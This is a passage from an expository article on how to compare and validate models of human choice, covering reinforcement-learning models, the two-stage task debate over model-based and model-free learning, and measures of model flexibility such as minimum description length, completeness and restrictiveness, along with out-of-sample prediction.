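| Learner-repeater | 14% | 4% | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| **Chance that the winner is the true model** | 54% | 80% | 68% | 68% | 97% |

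Reading across a row shows how often a true model wins. The random model always won when it was true, while the learner-repeater won only 30% of the time. Someone with real data knows only which model won, so they need to read down a column to see how often that winner is the true model. The random model won about 184 of the 500 contests and was the true model in 100 of them, or 54%. The learner-repeater won 31 and was the true model in 30, so the method is almost always correct when it picks the learner-repeater, even though it misses most people who both learn and repeat.

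The bottom row assumes that all five kinds of people are equally common. If 4% of real subjects chose at random and the rest were evenly divided among the other four kinds, only 17% of the subjects for whom the random model won would actually have chosen at random.

The random model won so often because many of the simulated learners and repeaters had a very low β. Their choices looked like coin tosses, which the random model could fit with fewer parameters. When Wilson and Collins added 1 to every β, the learner model won on 94% of the datasets it had generated, the repeater on 93% and the learner-repeater on 72%. A confusion table therefore applies only to the experiment and range of parameters used in the simulation. The same procedure works for lottery choices, for example to compare expected utility with dual theory, which distorts probabilities but values money in proportion to its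 amount.

### Check that the winner behaves like the subjects

A model can win a comparison merely because its rivals are worse, so the modeller should simulate the winner with its fitted parameters and check whether it reproduces the behaviour the study set out to explain. For prospect theory, that behaviour might be the fourfold pattern of seeking and avoiding risk.

Wilson and Collins describe an example from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2017). A simulated learner chose between two options, and from time to time the better option became the worse one. The researchers fitted two wrong models to its choices. The repeater model fitted better than win-stay, lose-shift because a learner that has settled on the better option usually stays with it through an occasional loss. But the repeater ignores rewards, so in simulations it couldn't switch in response to a reversal.

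The fit didn't reveal this failure because modellers usually calculate fit by predicting each choice from the subject's actual earlier choices. Once the subject has switched, the repeater's predictions switch too. In a free simulation, the repeater can copy only its own past choices. Wilson and Collins would discard it despite its better fit, but they also take that fit as a warning that win-stay, lose-shift leaves out something important.

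A simulation can also do the task too well. In another of their examples, a simulated person who can't see the symbols has to press the right one of three buttons for each of three symbols. One button is right for two of the symbols, so the person can still do fairly well by always pressing it. Wilson and Collins fitted a model of someone who can see the symbols to these choices. The model assigned the choices a high probability, but when they simulated it with the fitted parameters, it learned the task much better than the simulated person had.

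There is no agreed threshold for when a mismatch counts as a failure, but the modeller can at least report which patterns the winning model reproduces and which it misses.

### When the right explanation is not on the list

Simulations can only test explanations that somebody has turned into a model. A long dispute over the two-stage task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, shows how researchers can overlook a plausible explanation.

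In each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols. The left one leads to a pink place 70% of the time and a blue place 30%, and the right one does the reverse. At either place the person chooses again and either wins a reward or doesn't. The chances of winning drift, so there is always something new to learn.

Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning in this task. Model-free learning strengthens whatever action came before a reward, much as a habit forms, while model-based learning uses knowledge of how the task works to plan. Suppose someone picks the left symbol, ends up at the blue place, where left rarely leads, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick left again. A model-based learner becomes more likely to switch to the right symbol, because it leads to blue more often.

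Researchers therefore look at the stay probability, which is the chance that a person repeats the first choice on the next trial. They usually fit

log odds of staying = *b*₀ + *b*₁·reward + *b*₂·transition + *b*₃·reward × transition,

where reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and transition is +1 for the usual place and −1 for the unusual one. Model-free learning makes *b*₁ positive, because people stay after wins wherever they happened. Planning makes *b*₃ positive, because the effect of a win depends on how the person got there. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* cautions that these predictions change with the structure of the task, so a researcher who alters the design has to work them out again.

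In most experiments both numbers were positive, and researchers concluded that people mix the two kinds of learning. They also fitted a model with a weight from 0 (purely model-free choice) to 1 (pure planning). The median weight was 0.39 among the 17 people in Daw's study and 0.27 among 206 people in a 2016 study by Wouter Kool and colleagues.

### Planners who misunderstand the task

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argued that a pure planner with a wrong idea of the task can look like a mixture of planning and model-free learning. They had simulated two such planners in a 2018 poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*. One planner's model of the task wrongly halved the value of everything at the second stage after a particular first symbol was chosen. The other learned at a rate of 0.8 after a usual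 transition and 0.2 after an unusual one, as a person might if they thought unusual transitions were flukes they could mostly ignore. The standard analyses classified both planners as partly model-free.

A simplified example shows why this happens. Suppose there is only one option at each place, both places start with a value of 0.5, and β is 5. The left symbol is then better than the right by 0.4 times the difference between pink's value and blue's. An accurate planner with a learning rate of 0.5 picks left, goes to pink and wins. Pink's value rises to 0.75, so left is better by 0.1, and the log odds of staying are 0.5. The habit in the table adds 0.3 to the log odds of staying after a win and subtracts 0.3 after a loss. The muddled planner has no habit and uses the two learning rates from the poster.

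| Last trial | Accurate planner stays | Habit alone stays | Accurate planner with the habit stays | Muddled planner stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual place, won | 62% | 57% | 69% | 69% |
| Usual place, lost | 38% | 43% | 31% | 31% |
| Unusual place, won | 38% | 57% | 45% | 45% |
| Unusual place, lost | 62% | 43% | 55% | 55% |

The muddled planner and the planner with a habit have identical stay probabilities. For both, *b*₁ is 0.3 and *b*₃ is 0.5. Their choices could differ over several trials, but an analysis of one trial at a time can't distinguish them.

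Parameter recovery would not have exposed the problem, because a method can recover the weight perfectly from simulated mixtures and still return a mixture when the data come from a muddled planner. Model recovery would have exposed it only if someone had included a muddled planner among the candidate models.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to infer a person's values from these choices. A habit can outlast the wish that started it, so a habitual choice may be weak evidence of what the person wants now. A muddled planner is acting on a current wish but has a false belief about how to fulfil it, and would choose differently after learning the truth.

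### Better instructions

Feher da Silva and Hare also tested people. According to their later account for general readers, rewards in their earlier study of habits had sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither kind of learning explained. They concluded that their subjects had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story about magic carpets or spaceships that gave a reason for the unusual transitions. They expected this to reduce confusion, but hadn't predicted that the evidence of model-free learning would disappear.

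One version of the story had 21 subjects and the other had 24. The median weights were 0.76 for the carpets and 0.79 for the spaceships, far closer to pure planning than in earlier studies. In both versions, the coefficient *b*₃ was 5.9 times as large as in Kool's data, with 95% intervals of 4.7 to 7.2 and 4.5 to 7.3. These are large effects from small samples. Because the comparison is with a separate experiment, other differences between the studies may also have contributed.

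Two further results from the poster point towards misunderstanding. Some spaceship displays looked different but meant the same thing. A habit tied to one display should have less effect on another, but the small remaining effect of reward was about as strong when the display changed. The researchers also simulated the standard mixture model with its fitted parameters and compared it with their subjects over four previous trials instead of one. The patterns differed substantially, so the model failed to reproduce the subjects' behaviour.

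### Evidence that model-free learning is real

In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) instead told people almost nothing about the task. In their simpler version, the usual transition happened 80% of the time and people made no choice at the second stage. For the 67 healthy volunteers in the main analysis, *b*₁ was 1.17 in the first 300 trials and *b*₃ was only 0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 showed clear evidence of planning.

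The researchers then explained the task to 41 of the 57 people who weren't yet planning, and 21 of the 41 began to plan. Of the 16 who received no explanation, one began to plan. Feher da Silva and Hare had also found that better instructions increase planning, but Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues interpret the effect differently. They think people who don't know how a task works really do learn by direct reinforcement, and an explanation gives them the knowledge they need to plan.

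They included three planners with incorrect beliefs in their list of models, and all three fitted worse than the traditional models. They also note that Feher da Silva and Hare's muddled planners have a strong *b*₃, which their own subjects lacked. The simplified example above supports them, because the muddled planner's *b*₁ can't exceed its *b*₃, however different its two learning rates are, and in these volunteers *b*₁ was more than ten times as large as *b*₃. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports a similar result for 21 people who knew that their first choice affected what came next but didn't know how. Rewards made them repeat choices, and on average they showed no sign of planning.

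Comparing fits would still not reveal one misunderstanding. Suppose a person thinks that the first choice alone decides whether they win. If they keep track of how often each first choice wins and pick the better one, they are planning with a wrong model, but they behave exactly like a model-free learner. In the first session, however, the volunteers responded in 399 milliseconds after a usual transition and 514 after an unusual one, so they had learned something about the transitions that they weren't using in their choices. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues accept that their results are only indirect evidence about the original task, whose subjects do receive instructions.

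Evidence from people with good instructions is mixed. Held and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment in which keeping the options in fixed positions on the screen pushed choices towards model-free learning. The change appeared in the regression but not in the fitted weights. The same experiment gave 59 people the magic carpet story with the options changing sides as before, and their choices still looked like a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. Excluding those who failed a question about the task made no meaningful difference. This directly challenges Feher da Silva and Hare's result, although people can answer questions about the rules correctly and still hold mistaken beliefs that the questions didn't cover.

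Brain imaging hasn't settled the matter. Earlier studies reported that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, tracked prediction errors from both model-based and model-free learning. *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023) found flaws in those analyses and, after correcting them, no evidence of model-free errors there. It also found that instructions that led to more accurate planning made the task less effortful. This is evidence against the common view that people fall back on model-free learning to save effort.

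Held and colleagues still found a mixture in 2025. Their version had two pairs of spaceships. Each pair had one ship to each of two planets, and each ship always went to the same planet. A planner who finds treasure with a ship from one pair will choose the ship to the same planet from the other pair, while a model-free learner has to learn about each ship separately. Students who had first practised with frequent changes of pair had an average weight of 0.79, against 0.67 for students who had mostly seen the same pair repeat. The full mixture model fit much better than the three alternatives, but these were a simple model-free learner and two reduced versions of the mixture, not a planner with wrong beliefs. A student who planned but sometimes forgot which ship went where would also transfer less from one pair to the other. Held and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and reply that a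 shift between accurate planning and a less demanding, inaccurate model would be just as informative for their question. That is reasonable for a study of how people adapt to their surroundings, but it leaves open what the weight measures.

Direct reinforcement explains well what people do before they know how a task works. For people who have received instructions, a positive *b*₁ is weak evidence of habit until the researcher has compared that explanation with the misunderstandings the instructions make likely. More reliable estimates would not change this. In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) used reaction times to make the measures more stable, but someone who plans from the same misunderstanding throughout will also get a stable score.

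### Biased learning or a tendency to repeat

Modellers can make the same kind of mistake with the slot machines. Suppose a person has a learning rate of 0.4 after wins and 0.1 after losses, and both machines pay out half the time. If the person keeps playing one machine, its value settles around 0.8, where the average rise after a win equals the average fall after a loss. The value of a machine they rarely play stays close to where it started. If that was 0.5, the person comes to think their usual machine is much better and keeps choosing it. Someone who learns without bias but tends to repeat their last choice will also keep choosing the same machine.

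The psychologist Kentaro Katahira showed in 2018 that when people tend to repeat choices and the model leaves this tendency out, fitting the model exaggerates the difference between their two learning rates. Palminteri later refitted data from nine experiments with a model that included the tendency. The estimated difference shrank but did not disappear, so some of it is probably real.

The list must include both explanations, but that may not be enough. In the confusion table, people who both learned and repeated had a 26% chance of being classified as only learning and the same chance of being classified as only repeating, even though their learning was unbiased. The two explanations also call for different help. Showing the biased learner the machines' true payout rates would correct a false belief, but the repeater may already know the rates and press the same button anyway.

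## Measure how much behaviour the model could have fitted

The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit is weak evidence for a theory if the theory would have fitted almost anything. A model that gives the ticket buyer a separate probability of buying at every price will fit any record of purchases, so fitting one buyer's record is no reason to believe it. Roberts and Pashler wanted researchers to show that a theory could not have fitted some plausible results.

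Most researchers guard against this problem by penalising a model for each parameter, as Wilson and Collins did with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC penalty is *k*·ln(*T*), where *k* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of choices. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses 2*k* instead. Both criteria treat models with the same number of parameters as equally flexible, but such models can differ greatly in flexibility.

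### Two parameters can do one job or two

*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two two-parameter theories of choice under risk. One is expected utility with *u*(*x*) = (ω + *x*)^α, where ω acts like the money a person already has. The other is dual theory, in which people value money in proportion to its amount but replace each probability *p* with the weight *w*(*p*) = exp(−δ(−ln *p*)^γ).

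In the expected utility model, both parameters control how much the person dislikes risk. Someone with α = 0.5 and ω = 0.5 values 10%, 50% and 90% chances of winning 1 at 0.076, 0.433 and 0.876, and someone with α = 0.22 and ω = 1 values them almost the same, at 0.077, 0.433 and 0.875. In dual theory, the parameters have different effects, because δ raises or lowers all the weights while γ controls how sharply they respond to probability. Over the parameter ranges that Cueva simulated, the value of a 50% chance of winning 1 runs from 0.39 to 0.49 under expected utility and from 0.25 to 0.69 under dual theory.

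Cueva simulated 10,000 people who followed each theory. Each person valued 50 lotteries, with random errors whose standard deviation was a tenth of the gap between the two prizes. Cueva then fitted both theories to each person's answers and recorded how often each of four methods picked the right one.

| Theory that produced the answers | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation | Minimum description length |
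|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48% | 48% | 68% | 99% |
| Dual theory | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

Almost all of the mistakes are cases where someone who follows expected utility is classified as following dual theory. Random errors move that person's answers away from what expected utility predicts, and dual theory can often fit the result. Expected utility can rarely fit the wider range of patterns that dual theory produces. A modeller using AIC or BIC would therefore conclude that about half of the people who weigh probabilities correctly are distorting them.

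Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and scores its predictions for the rest. It has no explicit penalty for flexibility, but a model that fits noise should score worse. Here, the answers constrain α and ω so poorly that the true theory's predictions vary with the answers used to fit it. Dual theory's predictions vary less, so cross-validation often selects it even though it is wrong.

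### Penalise a model for everything it could have fitted

The minimum description length method treats a model as a code for recording data. A model that captures a real pattern allows a shorter record, just as "heads every time" is shorter than a list of a thousand tosses. The length of the record is

−ln P(data at their best-fitting parameters) + ln Σ P(*d* at its best-fitting parameters),

where the sum runs over every dataset *d* that the experiment could have produced. The first term measures fit. The second is the model's complexity, which grows with the number of possible datasets that the model could have fitted well.

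Suppose someone gets two chances to buy the lottery ticket, so there are four possible records. The first model in the table has no parameters and gives each record a probability of ¼, so its sum is 1 and its complexity is 0. The second has one parameter, the chance of buying. With the right value, it gives two purchases or two refusals a probability of 1, but it can give each of the two records with one purchase and one refusal at most ¼, so its sum is 2.5. The third can give any record a probability of 1, so its sum is 4.

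| Model | Complexity | Length if the person buys twice | Length if the person buys once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys half the time | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Buys with the same unknown probability each time | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| Anything can happen | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The third model always fits perfectly but never gives a shorter record than tossing a coin. The second model gives the shortest record if the person buys twice and the longest if they buy once.

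In Cueva's simulation, expected utility had a complexity of 1.88 and dual theory 5.12. Dual theory therefore wins only if it makes the answers at least 26 times more probable than expected utility does. With many possible datasets, the sum is impractical to compute, so Cueva uses an approximation:

complexity ≈ (*k*/2)·ln(*n*/2π) + ln ∫ √det *I*(θ) dθ.

Here *n* is the number of answers, and *I*(θ) measures how much the model's predictions change, relative to the noise, when its parameters change slightly. The first part depends only on the number of parameters and answers. It is 2.07 for both theories, so they differ only in the second part. As the number of answers grows, the first part dominates and the method approaches BIC. With only 50 answers, the part that BIC leaves out can determine the result.

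The method also sometimes selects the wrong model. When Cueva raised the noise to 18% of the gap between the prizes, it selected expected utility for 11% of the people who followed dual theory. If the data can't separate two models, the method tends to select the less flexible one, which may not be the true one.

### Two models of impatience

Cueva found the same problem with choices over time. A discount function λ(*t*) is the fraction of its value that a payment keeps when it is delayed by *t*. In hyperbolic discounting, λ(*t*) = (1 + *gt*)^(−*h*/*g*), and people are less impatient about distant delays than near ones. The constant sensitivity model, λ(*t*) = exp(−(*at*)^*b*), gives the same kind of pattern when *b* is below 1, but also allows the opposite pattern when *b* is above 1. Both models have two parameters.

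When hyperbolic discounting generated the data, AIC and BIC selected it only 62% of the time and cross-validation 58%, because constant sensitivity could mimic it. Minimum description length selected it more than 99% of the time. When constant sensitivity with *b* = 1.4 generated the data, AIC and BIC selected it more than 99% of the time, and cross-validation and minimum description length selected it 90% of the time. Minimum description length does worse when constant sensitivity is true and *b* is 1 or less, because it then tends to select hyperbolic discounting, which fits nearly as well and is less complex.

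The choice of method also mattered for real data from 67 people who valued payments at six delays. Constant sensitivity fitted slightly better than hyperbolic discounting, by 0.30 on the logarithmic scale, but its complexity was 0.94 higher. Minimum description length therefore picked hyperbolic discounting, while the other methods picked constant sensitivity. The two fitted curves were almost indistinguishable, so choosing between them would hardly affect predictions for those delays.

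### Count the outcomes a theory allows

In 1983 the economist Reinhard Selten and a colleague introduced a simpler measure, which Selten derived from a set of axioms in 1991. If a theory only says which outcomes can happen, its predictive success is

*m* = *r* − *a*,

where *r* is the share of observations that the theory allows and *a* is the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory that allows everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. So, on average, does one that picks its outcomes at random.

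Cueva applies this measure to an experiment in which 96 people planned their moves in a two-player game. Each person said whether they would cooperate if they went first, whether they would cooperate if the other player had cooperated, and whether they would if the other player hadn't, which gives eight possible plans. A theory of pure selfishness allows one of the eight plans, given what people could expect of others, and 13.5% of the subjects chose it. Its score is 0.135 − 0.125 = 0.01. A theory in which people partly consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do allows three of the eight, which 55.2% of the subjects chose. Its score is 0.552 − 0.375 = 0.177, the best of the five theories Cueva tested.

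Cueva also turned this winning theory into a code. Recording the subjects' plans with it took about 7% more space than treating all eight plans as equally likely. Like Selten's measure, this code gave the theory no credit for near misses. Adding a logit choice rule gave it some credit for them. For example, 32 people planned never to cooperate, which the theory rules out, but the logit version could give that plan a probability of up to 41%. With the logit rule, the theory shortened the record by about 11%.

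Selten's measure works less well for theories that are formulas. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) points out that the predictions of a formula with a few parameters form a thin surface in the space of all possible answers. The surface has no volume, so *a* is zero even if the surface passes close to almost every possible set of answers.

### Compare the fit to real and random data

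Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how closely a model can approximate behaviour, instead of whether it can match it exactly. They report two numbers. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in real behaviour that a model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

The baseline is a simple rule such as "people value every lottery at its average return". When many people answer the same questions, researchers can estimate the lowest possible error by predicting the average answer to each question.

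Restrictiveness is how much conceivable behaviour a model is unable to fit. Researchers generate random answers, fit the model to them, and compute

restrictiveness = average error of the fitted model / average error of the baseline.

A score of 0 means the model can fit any of the random data, and a score of 1 means it fits them no better than the baseline. The 2020 paper averages the ratio over the random datasets, while later versions, like the one used here, divide one average by the other.

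Suppose people value a 10% chance of a prize at 18% of the prize on average, and a 90% chance at 71%. The baseline values both tickets at half the prize, so it is wrong by 32 and 21 percentage points. One model supposes that people pull every probability towards the middle, so that a chance *p* is worth ½ + *c*(*p* − ½) of the prize, with *c* at least 0. The best value of *c* is 0.66, which leaves an error of 5.5 points on each ticket. With squared errors, the model's completeness is

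1 − (5.5² + 5.5²) / (32² + 21²) = 96%.

The table compares this model with two others, based on an example in Liang (2025), *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. One requires only that the 90% ticket be worth at least as much as the 10% ticket. The other divides all possible pairs of values into a 10-by-10 checkerboard and allows only the pairs in black squares. In the random data, each ticket's value can be anywhere from zero to the full prize.

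| Model | Share of outcomes allowed (Selten's *a*) | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better ticket is worth at least as much | ½ | 100% | 0.25 |
| Checkerboard | ½ | Over 99.9% | 0.002 |
| Pull towards the middle | 0 | 96% | 0.75 |

Selten's measure gives the first two models the same area, although the checkerboard can get close to any pair of values and is uninformative about people. The third model fits the real answers slightly worse than the others, but its fit is much better evidence because it fits most random answers poorly.

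### How flexible is prospect theory?

Fudenberg and colleagues applied these measures to a version of prospect theory with one parameter for the value curve and two for the weighting curve. The real data were people's values for 25 lotteries, and the random data were 100 sets of made-up values for the same lotteries. Each made-up value had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a clearly better lottery could not have a lower value than a worse one.

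Prospect theory was 95% complete on the real data, but its restrictiveness was 0.29, which means that it removed an average of 71% of the baseline's error when fitted to artificial choices. A modeller who saw only the 95% would greatly overestimate how much the theory captured about people.

Simpler versions show which parameters provide the flexibility. The baseline for all of them is expected value.

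| What the model can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value curve and both weighting parameters | 95% | 0.29 |
| Value curve and one weighting parameter | 84% | 0.43 |
| Both weighting parameters | 91% | 0.49 |
| Value curve only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

Adding the value curve to the two weighting parameters raises completeness by only four points and lowers restrictiveness by 0.20. These data are therefore weak evidence about how much people want larger amounts of money, which is what the shape of the value curve describes.

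Harder questions would make a good fit more informative. On a set of lotteries with three possible prizes, prospect theory's restrictiveness rose to 0.50.

### Fix the parameters beforehand

Completeness scores a theory using its best-fitting parameters, which researchers estimate from the experiment itself. Testing the theory on people left out of the fitting doesn't remove the advantage this gives it, because those people answered the same questions under the same conditions. Einsiedler instead asks how well a theory predicts with parameter values that researchers would have considered plausible before the experiment.

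In this approach, a theory includes both a formula and a probability distribution over its parameters. Einsiedler based the distributions on published estimates, drew 1,000 sets of parameters from each, and averaged their prediction errors. The data were 179 people's valuations of 25 lotteries over gains, and the baseline was the midpoint between a lottery's two prizes. Einsiedler tested prospect theory, expected utility, and disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what they expected.

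| Theory | Completeness with fitted parameters | Completeness with published parameters | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 97% | 64% | 66% |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 63% | 2% | 3% |

Expected utility keeps the largest share, but prospect theory still predicts better in absolute terms. The result is clearest for disappointment aversion. It does about as well as expected utility with fitted parameters, but with the published values it would have done hardly better than guessing the midpoint, so nearly all of its success with these data comes from fitting its parameters to them.

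The gap between explaining and predicting was even wider when the same people valued lotteries over losses. Prospect theory was 98% complete when fitted to those answers. With parameters from earlier research on losses, its completeness was −29%, so it predicted worse than the midpoint. The best-fitting value curve had an exponent of 1.40, which was very unlikely under the published estimates. Einsiedler attributes much of this to the two largest lotteries, where people seemed more averse to risk than a power curve can represent. Over gains and losses together, predicting each lottery's average return was 44% complete, compared with 17% for prospect theory with published parameters.

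A low score doesn't always mean that earlier estimates were wrong on average, because the method also penalises disagreement among them. In the example with two tickets, suppose earlier studies were equally likely to have put *c* at 0.46 or 0.86. The average, 0.66, is the best value, but completeness falls from 96% to 87%. The test was also slightly too easy for prospect theory, because its parameters came mainly from a review of 166 papers, one of which had reported the data that Einsiedler used, though a single paper has little influence on the average.

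### What the scores depend on

Completeness depends heavily on the baseline. Expected utility was 62% complete in Einsiedler's data when the baseline was the midpoint. With expected value as the baseline, the same prediction errors make it only 24% complete, while prospect theory still scores 95%. A modeller who reports completeness should therefore also state the baseline.

Restrictiveness depends on which random behaviour researchers consider conceivable. When Fudenberg and colleagues dropped the rule that a clearly better lottery can't have a lower value, prospect theory's score rose from 0.29 to 0.35. When they kept the rule but made small changes to how they drew the random values, the score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. Einsiedler reports 0.14 for prospect theory's formula, but this score isn't comparable with the others because Einsiedler divides by the error of the worst possible rule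 instead of the error of the baseline.

The same parameter distribution can also score very differently depending on whether it is used to predict one typical person's behaviour or to describe how people differ. Einsiedler tried a distribution that treated all of prospect theory's permitted parameter values as equally likely. Its completeness was −50% for the typical person but 70% for the population, because the subjects varied widely. The single best-fitting set of parameters scored 97% for the typical person and 29% for the population.

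The choice of questions affects flexibility too. Cueva simulated one-parameter versions of expected utility and dual theory. With a wide range of prizes and probabilities, all the methods identified the true theory at least 95% of the time. With a much narrower range of prizes, the shape of the utility curve hardly affected the answers, and the complexity of expected utility fell from 2.50 to 0.19. Cross-validation then correctly selected expected utility only 56% of the time, against 99% for minimum description length. When the probabilities all lay between 32% and 42%, cross-validation correctly selected dual theory only 49% of the time. Researchers can calculate complexity before collecting data, so a large gap in complexity between two models can show them in advance that their questions favour one of them.

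Completeness and restrictiveness can leave two models unranked. Expected utility is more restrictive than prospect theory but less complete, and Fudenberg and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide which matters more. Minimum description length always gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on assumptions about noise. If a model's noise can shrink to zero, its complexity becomes infinite, so Cueva had to set a minimum noise level. A lower minimum would have penalised extra parameters more heavily. With Cueva's minimum, the method assigned 86 of 179 people to a model with a single weighting parameter and only 15 to the fullest version of prospect theory. AIC assigned 29 people to the simpler model and 76 to the fuller one. For dozens of people, the choice of method therefore determined whether the selected model included a curved value function.

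None of these measures can separate observationally equivalent models. For the two-player game, Cueva left out the theory that people reciprocate kind and unkind treatment, because it allows the same plans as the theory that people care about the other player's payoff, but less so when they are behind. Both theories would get the same score on every measure, although people want to repay kindness under the first and want the other player to do well under the second.

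## Test the model on choices it has not seen

Prospect theory fitted Einsiedler's data on losses almost perfectly, but predicted the same data badly when its parameters came from earlier research. A modeller who had seen only the fit would not have expected this. Modellers usually guard against this problem by testing a model on choices they did not use to build it.

### Why a prediction might count for more

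Suppose Nadia and Tom study the same fifty decisions by one ticket buyer and arrive at the same formula. Nadia writes hers after looking at all fifty. Tom writes his after looking at twenty-five, then correctly predicts the other twenty-five. Many people would trust Tom's result more, even though the formula and the evidence are the same.

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought this was a mistake. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he argued that evidence supports a theory because of the logical relation between them, which doesn't depend on when anyone learned the facts. If the formula makes the fifty decisions probable, it does so for both Nadia and Tom.

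The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a different answer in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They treat Tom's success as evidence about how he built his formula. Overfitting means adjusting a model to the noise in the data as well as to the pattern. Nadia could have overfitted her formula to any of the fifty decisions, whereas Tom could only have overfitted his to the first twenty-five, and that would probably have made his predictions of the other twenty-five less accurate.

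For example, suppose someone puts a dollar value on each of ten tickets, then does it again a week later. Each answer is the ticket's true value to that person plus a random error with a standard deviation of $1. One model stores the first ten answers. Another values each ticket at its average return, which is always 50 cents away from the person's true value. The table gives the average squared error to expect from each model.

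| Model | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 0 | 2 |
| Average return | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The stored answers match the first round perfectly because they include the person's errors from that round. In the second round, their average squared error is 2, with 1 from those old errors and 1 from the person's new ones. The average return has an average squared error of 1.25 in both rounds, with 0.25 from its own inaccuracy and 1 from the person's errors.

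Hitchcock and Sober don't think that prediction always adds something. If everyone knows that Nadia used a method that penalises flexibility correctly, a successful prediction adds little evidence against overfitting. A modeller who uses all fifty decisions will also usually estimate the parameters better than one who uses half of them. So Hitchcock and Sober disagree with Keynes less than it first appears. But readers rarely know how many other models a modeller tried. Someone could fit all 256 of Stott's versions of prospect theory and report only the best one.

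A modeller can test a model without waiting for future choices by setting some existing ones aside before fitting, which researchers call holding them out. This works only if the modeller doesn't keep revising the model each time it fails on the held-out choices, because that fits the model to those choices too.

### A false model can predict better than a true one

The average-return model is wrong about every ticket, while a model with ten separate values could be exactly right. The statistician Galit Shmueli explained how the wrong one can still win in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). Shmueli distinguishes explanatory modelling, which tests a theory about what causes the data, from predictive modelling, which tries to forecast new observations. For squared errors, the expected error of a forecast is

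noise + bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much its predictions change from one sample of data to another. The stored answers have no bias but a variance of 1. The average return has a bias of 0.5 and no variance. If the person valued every ticket four times and the modeller stored the averages, the variance would fall to 0.25 and the two models would predict equally well. With more than four rounds, the stored averages would predict better.

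A modeller who wants forecasts from a small amount of data should therefore sometimes prefer a model known to be false. Someone who wants to learn what the person values can't rely on predictive accuracy alone, because a model may predict best only by being easy to estimate. In Cueva's simulations, cross-validation often chose dual theory for people who followed expected utility.

### Four levels of difficulty

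Tests of prediction differ in how far the new choices are from the old ones.

| What is new | Example for a model of ticket buyers | A likely reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Decisions by the same buyers, held out at random | The model fitted noise |
| People | Buyers who contributed nothing to the fit | The model fitted the habits of particular people |
| Problems | Tickets with other prizes and chances | The formula holds only for the old tickets |
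| Setting | Tickets described in words, or sold in a shop | Behaviour depends on something the model leaves out |

Tenfold cross-validation is the most common test of the easiest kind. It divides the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. If the division is random, the same person's choices end up in both the fitting and test data, so a model can score well by learning that person's habits. Testing a model on new people requires holding out all of their choices.

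The harder tests matter because models can make the same predictions on every easier one. If every ticket has a 10% chance of winning, testing on held-out choices or new people cannot distinguish the earlier risk-loving buyer from the one who overweighted that chance. Distinguishing them would require a new problem, such as a ticket with a 50% chance of winning.

The kind of model that predicts best can change with the setting. Models that combine psychological theory with machine learning have done very well when lotteries are described in numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) examines choices between options described in words, such as one that is appealingly consistent but can't offer surprisingly high rewards. For these choices, machine-learning models with no behavioural theory predicted better than those that relied on theory.

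### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model can't predict every choice. If someone buys the $4 ticket on 30% of the days it is on offer, the best forecast is that they will refuse it every day, which is right 70% of the time. A model that is right 68% of the time is close to the limit for this buyer. The same 68% would be poor for someone who buys the ticket on only 5% of days.

The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given the variation in people's answers. It corresponds to the lowest possible error in the completeness formula. Without an estimate of the ceiling, a modeller can't tell whether a low score means the model is missing a pattern or there is no more pattern to find.

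A noise ceiling also depends on what information the model is allowed to use. Suppose the buyer still buys on 30% of days, but in runs, so that on 86% of days they do the same as the day before. A model that always predicts a repeat will then be right 86% of the time, well above the 70% ceiling, which assumed that each day's decision was independent of the last.

### Which models carry over to new people and new lotteries

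Flexible machine-learning methods often beat established theories when the test data resemble the data used for fitting. Liang gives examples from bargaining, choice under uncertainty and the prediction of people's future jobs and wages. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

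In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2023), Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether such an advantage carries over to different data. They collected certainty equivalents for lotteries from 44 groups of subjects in 14 published papers. They compared expected utility and a four-parameter version of prospect theory with two "black boxes", flexible methods that contain no economic theory. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups by yes-or-no tests on their prizes and chances, then predicts a single value for each group. The other, kernel regression, predicts from subjects' answers to similar lotteries.

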